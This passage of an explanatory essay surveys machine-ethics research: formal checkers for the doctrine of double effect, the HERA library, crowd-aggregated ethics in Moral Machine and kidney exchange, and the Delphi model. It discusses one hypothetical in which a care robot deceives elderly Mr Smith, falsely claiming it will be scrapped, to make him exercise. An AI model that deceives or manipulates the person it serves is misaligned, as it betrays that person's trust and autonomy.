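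The program permits throwing the switch and forbids the push, as the doctrine's defenders would expect. The runs took a little over four seconds in total. But these are only two of the 19 trolley problems used in the psychological study. The team wrote 39 background statements for the first case and 38 for the second, so the result shows that a program can apply the doctrine to a situation once somebody has described it in detail.

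The two conditions about intention make no difference here, and only the last condition rules out pushing the man in front of a trolley. The background statements include an obligation to save the two people, from which the program infers that the agent intends to save them. No statement implies that the agent wants the man to die, so the program can't prove that the agent intends to kill him, even when the agent pushes him.

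The benefit condition is crude too. It depends on the difference between lives saved and lives lost, so killing 100 people to save 101 satisfies it as easily as killing one to save two.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to check systems that other people have built, including neural networks. The checker needs access to a system's intentions. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, so only the other complies with the doctrine. If a car's workings are hidden, nobody can verify which kind it is, because its own report of its intentions could be false.

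Some philosophers would take the two cars as a reason to doubt the doctrine. As Wołk explains, T. M. Scanlon criticised a version of it in which permissibility depends only on the agent's intention. Scanlon separates whether an action is permissible from what it expresses and when to blame someone for it. On his view, we could call hitting the dog permissible for both cars and still object to the second car's attitude. Ordinary judgement seems closer to the doctrine, though. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) cites research by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that how wrong people think an action is depends largely on the agent's state of mind.

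### How HERA runs several principles on one model

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library that can apply several moral principles to the same description of a situation. A person writes this description as a causal model, which lists the possible actions and consequences, the utility of each, what the agent intends by each action, and equations for what causes what.

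Their trolley threatens five people instead of two. The switch case needs two equations:

the one man dies = the agent throws the switch

the five die = the agent does not throw the switch

The man's death has a utility of −1 and his survival 1, while the figures for the five are −5 and 5. HERA counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. To check whether the man's death is a means to saving the five, it sets "the one man dies" to false and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The five still survive because the agent has still thrown the switch, so HERA classifies the man's death as a side effect.

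The 2017 paper doesn't include the bridge, but we can model it by replacing "throws the switch" with "pushes the man" in the first equation and changing the second to:

the five die = the one man does not die on the track

If HERA now sets the man's death to false, the five die. His death is therefore a means to saving them, so the push fails the last condition. A utilitarian program ignores this difference because it only adds up the utilities of the outcomes.

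| Case | Total if the agent acts | Total if the agent does nothing | Act utilitarianism | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 + 5 = 4 | 1 − 5 = −4 | Requires acting | Permits acting |
| Bridge | −1 + 5 = 4 | 1 − 5 = −4 | Requires acting | Forbids acting |

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, worked through both cases and reached the same verdicts. In their version, the push from the bridge fails two conditions, because they also scored pushing someone as bad in itself. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord included nothing against pushing, so in their version the push fails only one. The difference comes entirely from what the researchers put into the programs.

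The principles also give different verdicts in more ordinary cases. In one of HERA's examples, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by telling him, falsely, that it will end up in a junkyard if it can't motivate him. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. The example assigns a value of −1 to the false belief and 5 to his health, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie. Double effect forbids it, because he would not have exercised without the false belief.

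HERA's test for causes also gives an odd result when an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throw the heaviest man into the sea. According to Lindner and colleagues, double effect permits this because the man would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard doesn't count as a cause of his death. By the same reasoning, nobody could cause the death of a person who was about to die of something else. Perhaps the crew may sacrifice the man, but they would surely still be killing him.

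Programmers can add other principles to the library without replacing the old ones. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) added Kant's rule that we must never treat anyone merely as a means. When the principles disagree, a robot could express uncertainty and ask a person what to do, but people may blame it more if it does. *Felix Lindner Publications* summarises an experiment in which 80 people watched a video of a robot explaining a dilemma and its decision. People who hadn't met the dilemma before tended to blame the robot more for the same action if it sounded unsure.

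### Judging a whole plan

A robot usually needs a plan with several steps, and judging each step separately can give the wrong answer. For example, a utilitarian robot that judged steps this way would never accept a small loss now for a large gain later. Lindner and colleagues therefore extended the principles to whole plans.

It is harder to tell whether something is a means when more than one step produces it. Suppose a plan includes switching on a lamp and lighting a candle so that someone can see an object in a dark room. If we remove the light from only one step, the object is still visible, so the light doesn't seem to be a means to seeing it. We have to remove the light from both steps to find that it is. A program may therefore have to try every combination of steps in which a harm occurs, and a harm that occurs in 30 steps gives over a billion combinations.

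Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a plan against double effect is co-NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for co-NP-complete problems that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Checking that a plan contains no intrinsically bad action is easy, because the program only has to read through the steps. Checking a plan against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder than the double effect check, because the program has to rule out every plan with a better outcome. Lindner lists a 2020 journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, which also extends the principles to plans and studies how hard they are to compute.

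These are worst-case results. A household robot's plans will rarely cause the same harm 30 times, so the robot is more likely to go wrong because somebody described the situation badly than because it ran out of computing time.

### How the description decides the verdict

A person has to write HERA's causal models in advance, and Nallur objects that the agent can't revise them when it gets new information or enters a new environment. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that writing models by hand is a limitation and offer a partial remedy for utilities, in which the robot considers several models at once and updates its confidence in each as it watches people.

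In one example, a robot starts out unsure whether cakes are good or bad, and whether deaths are. It treats all four combinations as equally likely, so under double effect it is 50% confident that it may bake a cake and 50% confident that it may kill three people. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, its confidence rises to 80% for baking and falls to 20% for killing. But the robot is learning what people praise and condemn, and those people could be mistaken. A person also still has to write the equations and the intentions.

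Two people who agree about all the facts can still describe them in ways that produce opposite verdicts. In the 2019 model of the bridge, the man is either on the bridge or "dead on the track". If the program deletes the effect "dead on the track", he is back on the bridge and the five die, so his death counts as a means. But his body is what stops the trolley, and it would do so even if he survived.

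Another programmer could reasonably record the man's position and his death as separate facts. If the program then deletes only his death, he is still on the track, the trolley still stops and the five survive, so his death counts as a side effect. The program now forbids the push only because the model scores pushing as bad in itself. If the programmer thinks that pushing someone is wrong only when it leads to harm, she will score it as 0, and the program will permit the push.

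Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Almost anyone who uses a harm can claim to have intended only something very close to it, such as the man being in the way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test handles the bridge case better because it deletes the man himself instead of his death. But it can also reject actions whose harm is only a side effect. If the man on the side track had unlocked the switch earlier in the day, then without him the switch would be stuck and the two people would die. The test would therefore count his death as a means to saving them, although his death does nothing to help.

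In the 2019 version of double effect, the benefit condition requires the total utility of everything in the final state to be positive, so people whom a plan doesn't affect can change whether it passes. Suppose a robot diverts a trolley away from one person and kills four. The total is 1 − 4 = −3, so the plan fails. If the programmer adds ten people who are safe at home, with a utility of 1 each, the total is 7 and the plan passes. The 2017 version avoids this because it counts only the consequences that the action causes.

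The ban on harmful means also makes no exception for small harms. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes a smart home that followed the doctrine and would not evacuate. This could happen if, for example, a designer gave being woken at night a utility of −1. A fire alarm saves a sleeping family by waking them, so the program would treat the waking as a harmful means and forbid the alarm, however many people were in the house. The designer could prevent this by giving being woken a utility of 0, but only if she anticipated the fire.

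### Whether explicit assumptions make the verdicts easier to dispute

Defenders of these programs can reply that every moral judgement depends on how someone describes the situation, and that here the description is at least written down. A critic of the bridge verdict can point to where the programmer treated "dead" and "on the track" as one fact, change that description, and run the program again. She couldn't do this with a neural network that returned only "permissible".

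Researchers have automated part of this inspection. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes a method for identifying the facts that make a plan impermissible, such as that the plan includes lying and the model scores lying as bad. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes explanations that also refer to an alternative plan.

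I think the reply is right, but such explanations can only include what is in the model. If the programmer forgot that a child was on the side track, the explanation will omit the child. People also have to read the formulas carefully. Five referees reviewed Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's paper, and it still contains the extra "not".

### Language models as translators

Writing these descriptions takes time and training, so researchers have begun to use language models for some of the work. *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a language model that turns broad principles, such as doing good, into rules for a particular situation, which a person helps to refine. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), software agents based on Google's Gemini model worked with human annotators to translate moral answers into logic and look for contradictions.

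*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used the model Gemma-4 31B to find dilemmas in texts and encode the competing duties for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. The model was instructed that the two duties should exclude each other where possible, so a conflict found by Z3 may come from the instructions as much as from the story.

The clearest success rates are for bioethics arguments, not double effect. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), Farjami, Redondi and Valentino tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model on 103 arguments. In one, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The argument concludes that the doctor ought to treat him because he isn't competent to refuse, so his refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision.

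The language model translates the premises, the explanation and the conclusion into a formal logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o and a logic with a built-in rule that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, succeeded on 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%). Both models struggled with standard first-order logic, which has no such rule. More elaborate logics of obligation could express more, but the models made more syntax errors in them.

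Newer models may well fail less often than 23 times in 103. But success means only that the conclusion follows from the final version of the explanation. The model can achieve this by adding a missing premise, and the prover cannot check whether that premise is true of the patient. Small changes in the set-up can also greatly affect accuracy. *Making LLMs Reason?* (2025), which tested general logic problems instead of ethical ones, found that accuracy differed by up to 49.26% depending on how much extra information came with the task.

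A language model that described the bridge case for a double-effect program would have to represent the man's death and his position on the track as either one fact or two. Both descriptions are grammatical and consistent, so a prover would accept either, even though one can lead the program to forbid pushing him and the other to permit it. Someone would have to read the translation, notice the choice, and understand the doctrine well enough to know that it matters.

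## How Moral Machine voting and kidney exchange aggregate people's preferences

In the programs described so far, the designers or a few experts chose the moral standard. Designers can instead ask many people what they would do and combine their answers into one decision, so they don't have to settle which moral theory is correct. Researchers have tried this for driverless cars that can't avoid a fatal crash and for kidney exchanges that can't help every patient.

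### From 18 million answers to one decision

Moral Machine is a website where visitors judge what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. In each session, a visitor sees 13 dilemmas and picks one of two outcomes in each. In one dilemma, the car can kill either pedestrians, including a female doctor, or its own passengers, including a male executive and a girl. The site's creators wanted to study how people make such choices, and Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues realised that the same data could also be used to automate the choice. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), they used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people.

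Their system describes each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each type. For each voter it learns a weight for every feature, and it scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. People don't always choose the outcome they score higher, so the model treats their choices as partly random:

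chance that a voter chooses X over Z = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a gap of 0 into a 50% chance, a gap of 0.5 into 69% and a gap of 2 into 98%. The system picks the weights that make the voter's answers most likely.

The system then averages all 1.3 million sets of weights into one. It does this in advance because running over a million models would take too long once a car's brakes have failed. In a new dilemma, it chooses the outcome that scores highest under the average weights. Noothigattu and colleagues intended this as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

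### Why the car doesn't need to count votes

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Plurality voting counts only first places, while the Borda count gives an option points for its place on every ballot. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that they don't have to choose between such rules for their system. The proof uses a property they call swap-dominance. One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that puts the first above the second is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped.

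Suppose a car can hit a wall, swerve or go straight on, and voters rank the options like this:

| Wall above swerving | Share of voters | The same ranking with the two exchanged | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, swerve, straight | 30% | Swerve, wall, straight | 20% |
| Wall, straight, swerve | 20% | Swerve, straight, wall | 10% |
| Straight, wall, swerve | 12% | Straight, swerve, wall | 8% |

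The share on the left is larger in every row, so the wall swap-dominates swerving. Plurality, the Borda count and many other common voting rules treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and never make an option lose because voters moved it up. Any rule that meets these conditions can choose swerving here only if the wall ties with it. In the system's model of choice, the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, so the car can pick that option without holding a vote.

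But the theorem applies to the combined model, after the system has averaged the voters. Suppose there are only three voters and two options:

| | How much higher swerving scores than staying on course | Chance of choosing to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | −0.5 | 31% |
| Second voter | −0.5 | 31% |
| Third voter | 2 | 98% |
| Average of the three | 0.33 | 63% |

The system swerves, but the car would have stayed on course if each voter had cast one vote for the option she was more likely to choose. The third voter's preference decides the outcome because the model gives larger scores to people who choose more predictably, and averaging gives larger scores more influence. That may be a reasonable way to treat people with firm views, but it is a choice the designers made about how to count them when they decided to average.

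To test how much is lost by averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices in 3,000 test dilemmas with the results of a Borda count based on a sample of the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut, but this test doesn't measure whether the individual models are accurate. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test dilemmas, so the team could check the models' accuracy only with simulated voters. The learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each simulated voter gave 30 answers, but the real voters gave only about 14 each.

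Models predict people's choices better when each person answers more questions. Some of the team worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. Many of the voters answered up to 100 questions, and the models of these voters predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

### How survey answers break a tie between patients

Some people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and several sets often tie. For example, if one pair can swap with either of two others, each swap produces two transplants and leaves one patient without a kidney. Standard software chooses arbitrarily between tied sets.

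Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break such ties. They first asked 100 people on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk to name four patient attributes that a kidney allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. The most popular attributes were age, health problems that people bring on themselves and other health problems.

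The team gave each attribute two values, which makes eight types of patient. They then showed all 28 possible pairs to another 289 people and asked who should get the kidney. To turn the answers into weights they used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches:

chance of preferring patient A to patient B = weight of A / (weight of A + weight of B)

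If A has a weight of 0.6 and B has 0.2, the chance of preferring A to B is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 3 and 1 would give the same result. The team set the highest weight to 1.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
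| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. From the sets that reach this number, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight. It never gives up a transplant to help a preferred patient. Freedman and colleagues had asked people only to choose between two patients, so they had no evidence about whether people would save one preferred patient instead of two others.

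In simulations of five years of daily matching, both versions of the software matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard version matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. The weights made little difference except for patient-donor pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those in which the patient has type O and can accept only a type O kidney.

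Noothigattu and colleagues object that these weights measure how often people prefer one patient, not how much more good it does to save her. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young one is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues agree, and reran the simulation with weights in the same order but almost equal, ranging from 1 down to 0.993. The proportion of each patient type that was matched hardly changed.

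The size of the weights can still decide an individual case, such as when two sets of transplants tie and one would save the top and bottom types in the table while the other would save the second and third.

| Patients saved | Original weights | Nearly equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom types | 1 + 0.003 = 1.003 | 1 + 0.993 = 1.993 |
| Second and third types | 0.236 + 0.103 = 0.339 | 0.999 + 0.998 = 1.997 |

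The original weights favour the first set, and the nearly equal weights favour the second. Such cases must have been too rare, or too evenly balanced, to affect the overall proportions, but in each of them the choice of weights still affects which patients lose out.

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. They would want more than two values for each attribute, advice from medical experts, and a say for patients, donors and hospital staff. It is unclear whether any exchange has since adopted the method.

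### Whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that designers can't avoid moral commitments by handing the decision to the public. Drawing on earlier work by Seth Baum, they point out that someone still has to decide who has standing, how to measure people's views and how to aggregate them.

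A survey can't settle who should take part in it. Moral Machine counted anyone who visited the website, and the kidney study counted workers on Mechanical Turk. 412 Food Rescue included its donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg argue that the public should have a say in who gets a kidney, partly because the public pays for public hospitals. That is a good reason to include taxpayers, but it doesn't establish how much their views should count against those of people waiting for a kidney.

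The preferences these projects record depend on which features they include and how they ask the question. Moral Machine showed people the victims' sex and, for some, their profession, which many would say a car should ignore. It didn't show how likely each victim was to die. In the kidney study, only nine people named a patient's criminal record as something that ought to count, but Freedman and colleagues think many more might have agreed if the survey had asked about it directly. Both projects also made people choose one side, so someone who thought two patients had an equal claim couldn't say so. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a later website that lets people flip a coin instead.

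The lack of a coin flip is a bigger problem once a system combines the answers. Suppose 90 out of 100 voters give a victim's sex no weight, and the other 10 would rather save women. The average weight then favours women slightly. When the options are otherwise tied, a system that picks the highest score will always save the women, even though 90% of voters saw no reason to. Averaging cancels out errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove a small prejudice that no one offsets.

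I think Baum and Slavkovik are right that aggregation shifts the moral choices elsewhere rather than eliminating them. But the committees that run kidney exchanges also make such choices when they set priorities, often in an ad hoc way outsiders find hard to follow, whereas Freedman and colleagues at least published how they made theirs.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

Both projects surveyed each person once and treated the answers as that person's moral view. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by asking people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and their details. In one question, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had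 waited three years.

People split almost evenly on that question, and many also changed their own answer when asked it again. In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, the average person gave their more frequent answer to it 86% of the time, compared with over 99% on questions where nearly everyone agreed. Only five people never changed an answer.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of these inconsistent answers. The software asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they were least consistent when their other answers implied only a slight preference between the two patients.

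Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. Someone who answered at random would depart from theirs more than a third of the time. The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers in each session, and found that the models for the same person agreed slightly less with each other as the time between sessions grew.

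Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions. If they had worked out what they cared about, a designer should use their later answers, but if they were tired, the earlier ones are better. Their choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. If people waver at random between two patients they consider nearly equal, most of the wavering cancels out in an average over hundreds of people, as Noothigattu and colleagues expected. Changes in their answers don't cancel out if everyone tires in the same way. Wavering is a serious problem for a model of one person, such as a surgeon who wants software to apply her own values. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the error rate of one type of personal model was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable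 group than for the most stable one.

### Whether people reason by adding up weights

A model that adds up separate weights may misrepresent even a person who never changes her mind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who support this kind of research, doubt that each consideration has a simple weight. Many people think that having five children is a reason to give a patient a kidney, but they may not count the children at all if he has been convicted of child abuse. The model gives him the same credit for the children whether or not he has been convicted. A designer could add a term for that combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features.

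*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) draws on interviews with 20 members of the public about how they would allocate kidneys. It warns that if a model's form doesn't match how people decide, the model may be less reliable and people may not trust it. Twenty interviews can't show how common any way of reasoning is, but they can reveal reasons that a list of choices would not. For example, a person's choices might fit a model that counts a patient's age when the person was thinking about how many years the patient had left.

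### Correcting for ignorance and bias

One objection to aggregating people's preferences is that the public can be wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept this, and propose that software should predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. They compare their proposal with US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

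To make the correction, they suggest that researchers could give some participants more medical information than others and measure how much it changes their answers. Researchers could also leave out race, sex and religion, which most people in their surveys said should not affect who gets a kidney. Other details, such as a postcode, might still reveal a patient's race, so researchers should also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of getting a kidney. To detect confusion, they could compare people's choices when patients differ in three features with their choices when patients differ in nine.

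The case for the proposal is strongest when people are ignorant of relevant facts. Some participants in Freedman and colleagues' survey may have thought that skin cancer in remission was more dangerous than it is. If they changed their answers after learning the prognosis, most would probably agree that the new answers were better. The correction would rely on their own standards, without anyone imposing a moral theory on them.

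It is harder to apply to bias, because people disagree about what counts as bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's participants were divided over whether a patient's children or criminal record should matter. To someone who thinks they shouldn't, giving priority to parents is a bias against people without children, and more information about the patients won't settle that disagreement. Confusion is also hard to identify. If a person gives drinking more weight when she sees nine features than when she sees three, she may be overwhelmed, or the extra details may have given her a good reason to change the weight. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge this difficulty and say they haven't yet tested all of these methods.

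They also claim only that the corrected answers would be evidence of what is right, not that the answers would settle it. The realistic comparison is with current practice. A transplant surgeon told them that he had been woken at 3 a.m. and given a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. He had no time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some patients more than others. A model of what he would have said when rested and informed could have helped him, even if it was wrong about some patients.

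## How Delphi predicts ordinary moral judgements

The driverless-car and kidney projects each asked people about one kind of choice and combined their preferences into a group decision. Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), has a simpler task but covers far more situations. A user types in an act, such as mowing the lawn at 3 a.m., and Delphi predicts how most people would judge it.

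The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried a much smaller version of this in 2006. He trained a neural network on short cases of killing and letting die, each labelled permissible or impermissible. It was a simple recurrent network, which processes a description piece by piece and keeps a trace of the earlier ones. This let it combine the act with the reason for it in cases such as "Jill kills Jack in self-defence". Guarini put no moral principles into the network because he wanted to find out whether such models could support the particularists' doubts about general principles.

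Guarini's simulations suggested that a network could classify cases without stated principles, but that it was harder to reclassify them, as people sometimes do after comparing a case with a contrasting one. He concluded that particularists may underestimate how much some principles matter. When he later analysed the network's internal units, he could interpret them as arranging the cases by implicit reasons, but the network had no way to state those reasons.

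### How Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements

*Delphi* (2021), the paper that introduced the system, points out that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. In the peer-reviewed account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues explain that they taught the model such distinctions through examples instead of written rules. They trace the idea to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could show many people many cases and look for patterns in their judgements.

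The team started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that some of them had earlier helped to train on questions that require common sense. Moral judgements often depend on common sense too. For example, judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing that the socket is live.

They then trained the model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they compiled from four existing datasets.

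| Dataset | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts, with labels for offensive content | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut everyday scenarios | 21,000 |

The 1.7 million training examples do not each represent a separate human judgement, because the team's software created some of them by altering others. For example, it used the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which it paired with the answer "no, it is kind". It also turned statements into questions, combined actions with different amounts of background, and added irregular spelling and punctuation so that the model could handle careless typing.

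Delphi handles two main question formats. In the yes/no format, the user enters a moral claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", and the model answers yes or no. In the free-form format, the user describes an act, and the model classifies it as good, bad or up to the individual and adds a short phrase such as "it is irresponsible". The 2021 version also had a format for comparing two acts.

Training took about 72 hours and four passes through the data. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), who criticise the project in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, give the usual goal of such training, which is to minimise this quantity:

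loss = −(sum over all examples of log *p*(judgement | situation))

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the crowdworker's judgement of the situation. Suppose 70 out of 100 people call an act rude and 30 call it fine. The loss is lowest when the model gives "rude" a probability of 0.7 and "fine" a probability of 0.3. So at best, the model learns how the people in the sample would answer.

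### How Delphi compared with the language models of its time

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 examples from the Norm Bank that they had kept out of its training. Three crowdworkers rated whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. The team also tested OpenAI's language models.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, with no examples in the prompt | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
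| GPT-3.5, with no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, with no examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching, but their comparison of Delphi with GPT-4 is uneven because Delphi had trained on the Norm Bank, while GPT-4 saw no examples of the crowdworkers' judgements. A few examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy by more than 22 percentage points, which put it ahead of GPT-4 without examples. In another test, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the examples, or roughly 1,700. Some of its lead may therefore come from learning the conventions of the Norm Bank, such as which acts count as matters of personal choice.

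The comparison is also out of date. The three OpenAI models in the table date from 2020 to 2023, and much more capable general-purpose models have since replaced them. Delphi's lead over these older models can't show that a current model would benefit from the same training.

### When a change of wording changed the answer

A good predictor of moral judgement must change its answer when a detail matters. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It rated throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meat ball as rude. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind, and whenever they added context to a simple act, Delphi's judgement shifted in the same direction as people's. It also matched the size of the shift in 74.5% of cases.

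The team chose those situations, but the public began trying others after AI2 put a demonstration online in autumn 2021. AI2 (2021) reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks. Many users were looking for mistakes. One favourite, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, was the first version's judgement that it is immoral to violently mash potatoes to feed one's children. The word "violently" usually describes something bad, and the model apparently gave it too much weight. Nautilus found that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the unusual queries on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely would.

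Some descriptions are ambiguous. In the comparison format, Delphi rated stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than stabbing someone "over a cheeseburger". Talat and colleagues point out that the first phrase could mean using a burger as a weapon or stabbing a person who is holding one. The answer is sensible only under the first reading, and the output doesn't show which reading, if either, produced it.

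Jiang and colleagues measured another effect of wording by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as a sign of bias, and Delphi disagreed with about 105 statements, or 1.3%. The rate was highest, at about 6%, for groups such as poor and homeless people. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate of disagreement fell to 0.2%. "Have the right" can mean either that people are entitled to something or that their society grants it to them. Some of Delphi's errors may therefore reflect how societies treat homeless people more than prejudice against them.

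### What the team changed

According to Carnegie Council, the researchers admitted in a blog post that they had made mistakes, and said they were surprised by how hard people tried to expose Delphi's limits. The potato answer was gone by version 1.0.4. According to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, the website gained disclaimers about Delphi's purpose, and AI2 began to change how it reviews programs before public release.

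The team also used the public's questions as training data. They selected 78,131 queries, most of them about gender, race, religion, nationality or other social identities, and paid at least three people to check and correct Delphi's answer to each. The resulting model, Delphi+, gave answers that disagreed with 0.7% of the rights statements in the first wording, down from 1.3%, and with 0.1% in the second.

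Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. It divides a description of an act into parts, paraphrases it, and collects Delphi's judgement of each version and part. A separate program supplies the act's likely causes and effects, so a rule can apply even when the description doesn't mention the harm.

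These judgements often conflict, so the system picks the set with the highest score. It earns 3 points for keeping Delphi's judgement of the whole description, 3 for each judgement of a paraphrase it keeps, and 1 for each judgement of a part or from a rule. It also earns a point for every conflicting pair from which it drops at least one judgement. Suppose the only judgements are Delphi's approval of "mass genocide for the greater good" as a whole and five judgements from parts and rules that condemn it, each conflicting with the approval. Dropping the approval and keeping the other five earns 10 points, while keeping the approval earns 8, so the system drops the approval.

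| What the system keeps | Points for judgements | Points for conflicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Only the approval | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Only the five condemnations | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The system drops the approval, takes a majority vote among the remaining judgements, and condemns the genocide. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public, but 2% less accurate on ordinary examples from the Norm Bank. Delphi-Hybrid's advantage is that a person can find the judgement that caused a mistake and correct the rule behind it.

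### Delphi inside other systems

Researchers, including some of Delphi's team, have used it to steer software away from harmful actions in text-based games and to make chatbots safer. Jiang and colleagues also tried it in a program that writes short stories. The program, based on the older language model GPT-2, proposed several continuations and picked the one Delphi scored as most morally positive. Readers rated 100 of the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for qualities such as care and fairness than stories from the strongest alternatives, and the quality of the language didn't decline.

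The team also gave Delphi 100 training examples from each of two collections of hate speech. It then detected hate speech better than T5 and UNICORN, the models from which the team had built it, beating the better of the two by 4.05% on one collection and 5.81% on the other. This shows that training on moral judgements helps with a related task, but the team did not compare Delphi with software designed to detect hate speech.

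In these uses, Delphi's output is one input to a larger program, and nobody has to treat it as advice. If Delphi wrongly rejects a sentence about mashed potatoes, the story loses only that sentence. A mistake would matter more if a care robot used the same output to decide whether to hide a patient's tablets in his food.

### The critique by Talat and colleagues

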